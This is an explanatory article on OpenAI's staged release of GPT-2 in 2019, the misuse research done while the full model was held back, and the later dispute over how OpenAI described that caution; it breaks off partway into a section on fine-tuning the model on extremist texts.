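# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the later dispute over how OpenAI described it

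## What was GPT-2, and why is its release still argued about?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. The American company OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but, citing possible misuse, released three smaller versions before publishing the full one in November. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025 (from here on, the 2025 statement), OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It attributed that caution to its former belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all intellectual work at least as well as a person, would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting history and that none of the caution had rested on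 that belief. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage also feared people who raise concerns would have to produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" or be treated as alarmists. If GPT-2 is remembered as a case of needless alarm, people can cite it against any proposal to delay a later model.

### How a language model works

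Training a language model means drilling it on a single exercise. The program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the word that really did come next, and shifts the program's internal numbers slightly, so that this word would have come out more probable. Take the words "the cat sat on the". At the start of training the probabilities lie almost evenly across tens of thousands of candidates; after a very large number of repetitions on other text, "mat" and "sofa" stand far above "although". (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. OpenAI wrote of words in 2019, and the difference does not matter here.)

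Those internal numbers are the model's parameters. Engineers also call them weights, especially when they mean the file that stores them. GPT-2 came in four sizes, which OpenAI listed in spring 2019 as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The largest is the full model, which OpenAI withheld until November.

Researchers score the exercise with a measure called perplexity. For a text of N words,

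perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the word in position i, given all the words before it. Lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means that the model's uncertainty at each word was, on average, that of a blind pick among nine equally likely words.

To produce new text, the program starts from an opening typed by a user, called a prompt. It computes the probabilities for the next word, draws one from the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps checks the text against the facts.

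GPT-2 used largely the same method as its predecessor, GPT. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the model, described it as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of tolerable quality, OpenAI followed links posted on the discussion site Reddit and kept those with at least three "karma", roughly a net score of three votes from other users.

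A finished model can also be fine-tuned, or trained further on a chosen set of texts, to change the style or content of what it writes. This takes far less text and computing than the original training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and the resulting version could write product reviews for a requested star rating and product category. Both researchers and sellers of fake reviews could want such a model.

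### What GPT-2 could and could not do

According to OpenAI, GPT-2 could write coherently for a page or more and match the style of its prompt. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the samples were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It also repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had picked its published samples by hand, though it thought they were "not too unrepresentative".

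How much the failures matter depends on who is using the model. A success rate of one half is too low for a service that has to answer every question properly, but someone filling a website with fake reviews can read the output and discard the bad half.

OpenAI also ran GPT-2 on standard tests without training it on any of the material belonging to them, a set-up known as zero-shot. Some of the results:

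| Test | Task | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% | 92% or more |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% | 95% or more |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Choose the noun missing from a story | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Choose the name missing from a story | 89.1% | 82.3% | 92% |

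On LAMBADA, the perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6, compared with between 1 and 2 for people. These results were records, but on the first two tests they were still far below human performance. On practical tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions, GPT-2 did worse than systems built for them. OpenAI was struck that it could do these tasks at all, since nobody had trained it to, and expected more data and computing power to improve the results.

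Later systems are far more capable than GPT-2. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

### Published weights and API access

Much of the argument depends on what a developer hands over when it "releases" a model. One option is to publish the model's weights, now called an open-weight release. Anyone can then download the file, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, as OpenAI explains on a help page for its current open models. At four bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 takes up about six gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

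Such a file cannot be recalled once strangers hold copies. The developer does not know how many copies there are or what their owners do with them, and correcting the original does not change the copies. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models under the name gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (which dates GPT-2 to 2020, a year late). In the accompanying *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their safety training, and that it could not then add protections or revoke anyone's access.

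The other way is through an application programming interface (API). The weights stay on the developer's servers, and a customer's program sends text over the internet and receives the model's continuation. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can watch for abuse, limit or close accounts, and replace the model quickly. The developer can't recall a fake article that has already left the server, any more than it could recall a downloaded file, but it can stop the abuser from using the model to make more.

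OpenAI took this route in 2020 with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few organisations could have run such large models themselves. Misuse would also be easier to deal with, which made an API feel "inherently safer" when nobody could foresee all the uses. Only the third reason is about safety, so the move to an API is weak evidence of how worried the company was.

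Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as thezvi, defended the 2019 decision on the grounds that a developer can release a model later but can't take back one it has already released. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he pointed out that critics had wanted the full GPT-2 as an open model at once, before anyone understood what its effects might be. He thought those effects turned out to be minor, but that the sensible way to find out was to keep the ability to switch the model off in the meantime. His argument doesn't establish how long a developer should wait, and waiting also disadvantages researchers who could have used the model.

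### OpenAI in 2019, and Miles Brundage

OpenAI had no API or any other product in February 2019. In a later comment to a US government agency on open model weights, it called its 2020 API its first product. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) says it began as a "research house" for safe AI, and research laboratories publish their results. The GPT-2 decision was therefore about which files to publish, when, and which outside researchers might see the rest. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from the year before, had said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". By the time of the 2025 statement, OpenAI was a very different organisation, which investors had valued at 157 billion dollars the previous autumn.

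Brundage wrote the February 2019 post with six co-authors and is the first-named author of the May update. He came to OpenAI from academic work on science and technology policy and stayed for more than six years. By his own account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he started as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and ended as senior advisor for AGI readiness, telling executives and the board how prepared the company was for much stronger systems. He left in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

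Brundage therefore witnessed the decision first-hand, but he was also defending his own work. He seems less likely to have been acting on a grudge. In the same farewell, he called his role essentially his dream job and advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, although Meyer wondered whether the loss of parts of Brundage's remit to newer executives had finally prompted him to leave. OpenAI's account of 2019 has a weakness too, because whoever drafted the 2025 statement was mostly describing other people's reasons. At least five of the seven people who signed the original post had left by March 2025: Brundage, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic.

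OpenAI settled on a staged release for GPT-2, publishing a family of models in steps, smallest first, with time between the steps to study the effects. Today it follows the principle of iterative deployment, which means putting successive systems into use and learning about safety from that use. After two years of running its API, OpenAI wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Brundage regards the handling of GPT-2 as an early instance of iterative deployment, but OpenAI's 2025 statement presented it as the approach that iterative deployment replaced.

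### A story still in use

OpenAI has since changed its account again. In April 2026, its chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the company had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure of the effects on society. He called the worry misplaced, "obviously in retrospect", but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Altman agrees with the 2025 statement that the worry was misplaced, but his account of where iterative deployment came from is much closer to Brundage's. He does not mention sudden AGI in explaining the nervousness.

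That same month, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of what the model could do to computer security, and journalists cited GPT-2 as the precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* distinguished the cases by their evidence. Anthropic could point to thousands of serious software flaws that its model had found, one of them 27 years old, while OpenAI in 2019 had samples of passable prose. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, saw the same publicity routine in both episodes. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after Anthropic had begun selling a model with added guardrails, he noted that the Amodeis and Clark had also signed the GPT-2 post. Clark had by then grown more wary of arguing from forecasts. Five years after GPT-2, in remarks that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, he warned against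 using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy.

The Decoder and Marcus both sum up the 2019 announcement as "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in OpenAI's post.

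## What did OpenAI say and do in 2019?

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps over almost nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, lists the steps by month. The exact days come from the dates of the accompanying posts or, for May, from the file dates in *gpt-2*, OpenAI's public code repository.

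| Date in 2019 | Parameters (earlier label) | What OpenAI released | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (117 million) | Smallest model, code for generating text, technical paper | Fear that people would misuse the full model; a wish to start a debate about publishing |
| About 3 May | 355 million (345 million) | Second model, sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector | Much less risk than the full model; many others could already train one like it |
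| 20 August | 774 million (762 million) | Third model, technical report, template for a sharing agreement | No misuse found so far; useful applications |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Full model, a better detector | No strong evidence of misuse; help for research on detection; a complete test case for other developers |

The models have two sets of labels because OpenAI miscounted their parameters. By August it had added a note to the repository saying that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". The note mentions only the two smallest models, but OpenAI also changed the third model's count from 762 to 774 million between the May update and the August post. The models did not change, so "345M" and "355M" refer to the same model. By the corrected counts, the February model had about 8 percent of the full model's parameters, the May model 23 percent and the August model half.

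### The announcement of 14 February

On the first day, OpenAI withheld the larger models, its training code and the training data. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said people might use a system like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It added that there might be other misuses it could not yet anticipate. Just before these misuses, it listed four uses it welcomed: writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition.

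People were already doing all four of these harmful things by hand, but OpenAI wrote that its results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that fake content and disinformation campaigns were becoming cheaper to produce. Brundage explained some of the reasoning on the same day in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview with three members of OpenAI's policy staff. He said that a trained system is easy to copy, which affects how it should be released. He was impressed by the coherence of the samples, and also by GPT-2's ability to produce them at "a superhuman rate and scale".

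The post did not estimate how much cheaper a disinformation campaign would become, and it reported no trial of any of the four misuses. The closest thing to a trial was the Amazon review generator. OpenAI inferred from the samples what a stranger might do with such text, and it was fairly open about this. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told reporters that you have to experiment with a model to find out what it can do. BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released* quotes him as adding that "many more people than us" were better at working out malicious uses.

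OpenAI also wanted to set an example. In its Charter, it had expected to publish less in future and expected safety concerns to make it more important to share "safety, policy, and standards research". The February post presented GPT-2 as possibly the "early beginnings" of that change. OpenAI noted that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long argued about when to publish dangerous results, and it hoped its own decision would serve as a case study for AI. In the same passage it wrote the often-quoted line "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", but it was much surer that AI researchers would eventually have to face the question of publication norms.

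OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could still reproduce the work and publish it even if it withheld the model. It expected, at most, to limit the initial set of organisations able to do so and to give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. It also urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. OpenAI ended the post by promising to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

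Brundage conceded on the podcast that labs had withheld models and code before. He thought GPT-2 was different because OpenAI had explicitly given misuse as its reason and had announced the decision in a way meant to provoke debate. His colleague Amanda Askell similarly said that OpenAI did not feel comfortable releasing the model and was being honest about that.

### How the press arrived at "too dangerous to release"

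The phrase "too dangerous to release" was circulating within hours. By the afternoon of 14 February, people were commenting on a Slashdot thread, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019), whose full title ends with "Say Creators". The thread was almost certainly about the Guardian's story, since the passage it quotes describes giving GPT-2 the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a test that BetaNews credits to that newspaper. A day later, Cockburn (2019) reported the same worries about fake news and impersonation in the Independent, under a headline that omitted "may be", *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Wired's headline, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", also omitted the attribution to the creators. It survives in the show notes to Practical AI's *OpenAI's new "dangerous" GPT-2 language model*.

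By November, headlines were using the phrase "too dangerous to release" to identify the model. On the day the full version came out, the technology site The Next Web ran *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). The Verge's headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous*, attributed that judgement to OpenAI.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" was not OpenAI's own, but the headline with "may be" is an acceptable summary of the announcement, because OpenAI did withhold the model and gave danger as the reason. The later versions make this sound like a permanent finding about the model. They leave out that OpenAI was unsure whether it was right and had said it would return to the question in August.

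OpenAI helped the newspapers by giving journalists early access to its results under an embargo, so that all the stories appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained that reporters had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up", he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. OpenAI did thank several outside academics, including Allan Dafoe and Ryan Calo, for comments on drafts of the announcement, but commenting on a draft doesn't let a researcher test the model. Clark spent the following days trying to steer the conversation back to how to assess such risks.

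He can't have been entirely surprised by the coverage, because he had asked for some of it. In the podcast he compared OpenAI to a manufacturer whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, he said, but that was "sort of what we did here". He believed journalists thought the hazards of AI deserved more coverage, and he wanted to see whether giving them one to report on would produce a better discussion. The experiment was defensible, but it meant making the danger the headline, which weakens any complaint that the press then did so.

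Many machine-learning researchers saw the staged release as a deliberate attempt to create hype and thought the secrecy made the work harder to verify, according to a review of the year by CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even when they did not think this model especially risky. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* described the media reaction as overblown and noted the complaints about OpenAI's self-promotion.

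### May: a second model and a name for the method

In early May OpenAI updated the February post to say that it was now using two mechanisms to publish GPT-2 responsibly, and that it hoped to use them for later models too. The first was staged release, under which it published the 355-million-parameter model. The second was partnership-based sharing, which meant giving unreleased models to selected outside researchers under a legal agreement. OpenAI offered the two larger models this way to partners in AI and security research.

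OpenAI judged that the new model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one but substantially less than the full one. It also believed that many others were already well able to train something equally capable. For the first time it listed what had gone into the decision:

- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text out of each size of model
- how much a person had to contribute to the process of generating text
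- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon
- signs of actual use, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations of what was possible, such as the review generator
- how strongly people wanted the models for beneficial purposes
- the views of experts and of people with a stake in the outcome

The second factor affects some misuses more than others. If a person has to read ten outputs to find a good one, the model may still help a propagandist who needs one article a day, but it is much less useful to a spammer who needs a hundred thousand messages. The third factor affects how much withholding achieves. If somebody else will publish an equivalent model next month, withholding one's own delays access to such a model by a month.

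These factors are sensible, but OpenAI gave them no weights or thresholds, so an outsider could not have used the list to work out whether the 355-million-parameter model should be public and the 774-million-parameter one should not. OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of the factors. In November, Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and saw "an urgent need" for principled ways of doing so.

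The May release also included material for studying or detecting machine-written text. OpenAI published around 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, covering all four sizes, along with part of the training data and a simple program for distinguishing the samples from that data. Anyone could read large amounts of the full model's output six months before they could run it. The samples were useful for detection research, which needs examples more than the model itself, but they did not show what GPT-2 would write after fine-tuning.

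### What the partners signed

By August OpenAI had four partners, and it named them and described their tasks. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after the model was fine-tuned.

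Under the contract, as Solaiman and colleagues summarised it, a partner could use the model only for internal research, and only for purposes listed in an annex written for that partner. It could not pass the model on or make money from it. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on grounds of safety. OpenAI's liability was narrowly limited, while the partner's was unlimited. A university's lawyers may be slow to accept such terms, and Solaiman and colleagues mention "extensive negotiation". Some partners received a secure interface for generating text, either with the model or instead of it, which was a small private forerunner of the API that OpenAI opened to customers a year later.

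The arrangement let outsiders examine the full model while it was withheld from the public, which answered part of Gardner's complaint. But they were not independent auditors, because OpenAI chose them, could review their papers before publication, and included the researchers from Cornell and Middlebury as co-authors on its own report. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that every additional partner makes a leak more likely, that each contract takes detailed negotiation, and that private sharing can put researchers without large computing budgets at a further disadvantage.

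OpenAI took the wider question of publication norms to the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations to which it belonged. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes a dinner that they hosted together in early March. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether it should publish a piece of research. In June the two organisations began a joint project on publication norms, but it had not published anything by the time OpenAI released the full model.

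### August and November

OpenAI had promised to revisit its release strategy after six months, and it did so six days late, on 20 August. Its follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019), announced the 774-million-parameter model, a technical report and a version of the partnership contract that other organisations could reuse.

In the post, OpenAI reported evidence that readers found GPT-2's text convincing and that software could not detect it reliably enough. It wrote that the first of these findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Its reasons for going ahead anyway were mostly in the technical report. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and had seen several beneficial uses, including programs that complete code or correct grammar, so it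 concluded that releasing the larger model would do more good than harm.

Clark gave the magazine a different reason. He said that if the field ever succeeds in building AGI, it will need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and where none exist "you have to generate [your own] evidence". This restates the second purpose given in the February post. On that view, the GPT-2 release could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had chosen a gradual release for a similar model, Grover, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

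OpenAI published the full model on 5 November. Further delay would have protected little, because other organisations had released larger language models since August, as OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give others "a test case of a full staged release process". The more immediate purpose of the release was to help researchers detect GPT-2's output, and OpenAI published a stronger detector alongside the weights. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

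OpenAI was also "more inclined" to release the full model because readers found its text only slightly more believable than the August model's. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because the August model was already public and OpenAI could withhold only the difference between the two. But if a developer releases models in small enough steps, comparing each new model with the last one released will nearly always favour release. A developer relying on this comparison also needs to ask at some point whether the whole series has gone too far. OpenAI partly did so by continuing to watch for misuse of the models it had already released.

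Solaiman and colleagues also made a broader argument. Since OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, they wrote, "security through obscurity" could not be the strategy from then on, because motivated people could rebuild the model without help. This argument had been available since February, when OpenAI published the technical paper on the first day and acknowledged that others could reproduce the work. Over the next nine months, some evidence emerged about who was interested in misusing the model, and there were several cases of other people building a similar model.

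The "full" release did not include everything OpenAI had withheld. The timeline by Solaiman and colleagues lists the publication of part of the training data in May, but never of the full dataset or the training code.

### Was the staging planned from the start?

In the November post, OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan". Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had adopted a staged release in February "instead of releasing the full 1.5 billion model". Anyone who read only these texts would assume that in February OpenAI planned a series of four releases.

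OpenAI did not mention a plan to release GPT-2 in stages in anything it published in February 2019. Its announcement said that it was not releasing the trained model and was releasing a much smaller one instead. It promised a discussion after six months but did not commit to any particular decision. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its May update. In the highlights that 80,000 Hours published from its interview with three OpenAI staff members, none of them mentioned releasing further sizes, and Askell said that they did not feel comfortable releasing the model.

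The best evidence for an earlier intention is an undated copy of a page of instructions in the code repository, which must come from before the May release, when only the smallest model was available. OpenAI wrote there that "for now" it had released only the 117-million version, that it had "not yet released GPT-2 itself", and that it was "still considering release of the larger models". The last phrase calls for a little caution because OpenAI never deleted it, even after the largest model came out. In the early copy, however, it agrees with the rest of the page. OpenAI was keeping the possibility of larger releases open, but it had not decided on them, or at least was not saying that it had.

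People who followed the matter closely understood it the same way. On 2 April, a month after dining with OpenAI to discuss the subject, Leibowicz and two colleagues described its "recent decision to restrict publication" of GPT-2 to a paper without the trained weights, which overlooks the small model. By late August one of the three, Peter Eckersley, was telling MIT Technology Review that "the staged release of GPT-2" had been a useful experiment. The magazine wrote that OpenAI had "revised its stance" in May, and CSET also dates the announcement of a staged release to the May update.

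As late as May, OpenAI had not committed to releasing the full model. It hoped that further research would give it "the confidence to publish larger models". OpenAI first stated a plan to release the full model in its August post. It expected to do so "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind.

Most likely, OpenAI withheld the model in February without having settled what would come next, decided some time before early May to release it in stages, and made full release its stated plan in August. Some of the staff may have had the whole sequence in mind from the beginning, but the announcement didn't mention it, although doing so would have answered much of the criticism. The word "original" in the November post is accurate if it refers to the plan of May or August, but misleading if it refers to February.

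OpenAI had not published a release schedule when researchers objected in February that it was keeping its model to itself, so they had not overlooked one. The lack of a schedule does little to weaken Brundage's later view that GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment. Deciding on each step after seeing the results of the previous one is arguably closer to that idea than following a timetable.

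## What was learned about misuse while the full model was held back?

OpenAI's decisions in May, August and November rested partly on what it had learned about misuse since February. It watched for people abusing GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University measured how believable readers found the model's articles, and its partners at the Middlebury Institute tested whether the model could produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI and several outside groups also tried to build software that recognises machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues summarised most of this work in a report that OpenAI first published in August and expanded in November.

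### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of people with few skills and little money, who may be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. The middle tier consists of programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, some of them state-sponsored.

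Unskilled people can still do damage. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and trolls fed it offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets and Microsoft removed it. GPT-2 does not learn from its users, so nobody was likely to corrupt it this way, but anyone could give it a malicious prompt.

To look for the two lower tiers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also consulted security experts and talked to defence and intelligence policymakers. It did not disclose its exact monitoring methods, because drawing attention to a source makes it less reliable in future. Researchers who study extremist groups have the same problem. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results.

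OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but found no one doing it. The discussions had declined by mid-May. The participants understood little about machine learning, and in later checks OpenAI saw no sign that they had the resources, skills or plans to act. It found no clear case of people sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. In November OpenAI added that some of the discussions concerned spam and phishing, but it had still seen no code, documentation or actual cases.

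Solaiman and colleagues do mention "a small number of cases of explicit public plans for misuse" but don't describe them. They also believed that press coverage of GPT-2's first release had prompted the talk of misuse. If they were right, OpenAI's publicity created some of the interest the company was monitoring.

Programmers had meanwhile built bots that let people use GPT-2 on Reddit and the chat service Discord, and had shared the code openly. OpenAI rated the potential for abuse as high because many malicious groups organise on both services. But it expected that turning such a bot into a working malicious tool would take time, and it judged the immediate risk to be minimal.

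OpenAI could find out very little about the top tier. It knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It thought advanced groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but such groups have no reason to discuss their plans on a public forum. OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and that governments and specialised companies were better equipped to track them. By November it had concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers.

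Finding no misuse is good evidence that there was none only if the search would probably have detected it. The search probably would have detected misuse by the bottom tier, since these people like to talk. The evidence is weaker for programmers in the middle tier, because someone who makes money from spam has little reason to publish the tool. It is almost useless for states, as OpenAI more or less acknowledged.

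Until 20 August, the public could download nothing larger than the 355-million-parameter model, and the 774-million-parameter model was public for only eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full one. The monitoring could therefore show only that nobody was visibly misusing the smaller models. A staged release is supposed to work this way, but it gives a warning only if the people who would abuse the large model try a smaller one first.

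### How believable were the articles?

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government, and Miles McCain, the founder of a digital rights advocacy group, carried out the Cornell research. They ran several surveys in 2019, and the results are easy to mix up because some of the percentages are similar.

| Survey | Model | How they chose the texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, July | 355 million | Best 3 of 20, by hand | 58 to 72% of readers found the text credible, against 83% for the real article |
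| Larger models, summer | 774 million and 1.5 billion | Best 3 or 4 of 20, by hand | About 75%, statistically similar to real articles |
| Automated study, October | All three | No selection by hand, 200 texts per model | Average scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 |

Kreps and McCain described the first survey in an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs, which Majalla later reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They imagined a campaign in which people write the opening of a false story and GPT-2 supplies the rest. For the test, they used a real New York Times report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. All 500 respondents read its first two paragraphs, then either the rest of the article or one of three continuations by GPT-2.

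In its August post, OpenAI cited the 72 and 83 percent as evidence that people found GPT-2's text "almost as convincing" as the newspaper. OpenAI said that the lower figure came from one group of readers and, in a footnote, that a person had selected the samples. But the comparison sets the real article against the most successful of three texts that Kreps and McCain had picked from twenty. Solaiman and colleagues give about 66 percent for the same model, probably the average of the three, which makes the gap 17 points instead of 11. Each group had only about 125 readers, so by a rough calculation an 11-point gap is only just too large to put down to chance.

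The selection by hand also let through errors it was meant to exclude. According to the methodological *Appendix* (2020) to the later journal article, Kreps and McCain discarded stories with bad grammar, factual errors or a wandering subject. As examples of such errors, it cites one story that called the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist, and another that explained DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in texts that the respondents read. The text about Lieu also quotes a Mr Kim on "comprehensive sports management restoration along the iron road". More than half of each text's readers still called it credible.

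About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media. A similar proportion of those who read the least credible of the three GPT-2 texts said they would share that. For someone spreading disinformation, whether readers will share a text may matter more than whether they believe it.

With the two larger models, readers rated the selected texts about as credible as real articles, and one text from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real one. (The *Appendix* gives two conflicting sets of dates for these surveys. July and August fit best, since OpenAI had the results by 20 August.) In a later summary, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers had found the smallest of the three models "much less credible than the Times piece". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim of "almost as convincing", which was based on that same model but fits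 the results for the larger two better.

In October, Kreps and McCain ran a study without hand-picked texts, because a large spam operation would not choose its texts by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, and a short program called StoryCleaner removed advertisements, requests to subscribe and unfinished final sentences. For each model, 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain converted the sum of the three ratings into a score between 1 and 10.

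The average rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million to the 774-million-parameter model, but only by a statistically insignificant 0.19 from there to the full model. If the conversion was linear, the full model's 6.91 corresponds to an average answer just below 3 out of 4, or roughly "somewhat believable". Slightly more readers gave the full model's text the top mark on all three questions, with 19 of 200 doing so compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. The *Appendix* also compares the whole spread of scores and finds no detectable difference between the two largest models.

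The October study didn't include a real article for comparison, so its results can show how the models rank against one another but not how close any of them came to journalism. Its scores also use a different scale from the earlier percentages, so comparing the two can't show how much the selection by hand had helped.

Readers' comments help explain why the gaps between models were not larger. Many readers noticed mistakes or missing sources but excused them because the story seemed plausible. Accuracy varied more between the models than clarity or believability did, but it mattered less to readers. One reader did object to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two "long and bitter nuclear wars". Several readers suspected fake news, but none suggested a machine had written it.

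Kreps and McCain recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the October study, about six in ten had a college degree, nearly twice the share in the American population. The researchers thought such a sample might be harder to fool than the public, and in the later journal article, respondents with degrees were less credulous. The results may therefore understate how credible the public would have found the texts.

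### From believing to being persuaded

The journal version of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* appeared in November 2020, a year after OpenAI released the full model. In it, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) concluded that people are "largely incapable" of distinguishing AI-written text from human-written text. This goes a little further than the surveys, which asked whether a story was credible, not who or what had written it. The article discloses that Brundage worked for OpenAI at the time, that OpenAI had given early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that Kreps had paid for the research from her own research funds.

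The article adds an experiment on immigration, a more divisive subject. The full GPT-2 continued Huffington Post (left-leaning), Fox News (right-leaning) and Associated Press stories about migrant caravans. Respondents read an original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content. They tended to find a story more credible if it suited their politics, even though it did not name its source. None of the stories changed their views on immigration. In a summary for political scientists, Kreps and colleagues wrote that credibility is not the same as persuasion, at least on the topics they had studied.

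This is an important limit on the alarming percentages, but it would not have entirely reassured Kreps and McCain. They pointed out in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, that Russia's Internet Research Agency, a major source of false stories in the 2016 American election, had tried to entrench people's views rather than change them. A campaign can also produce so much noise that citizens stop paying attention to any news. The surveys could not measure either effect because each person read a single story once.

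### Fine-tuning on extremist texts

Kreps and McCain had written in Foreign Affairs that it was hard to make GPT-2 argue for a particular point of view. The terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuning removes much of this difficulty. Its researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. They fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-2 on each collection and had each version produce about fifty texts from the same neutral opening.

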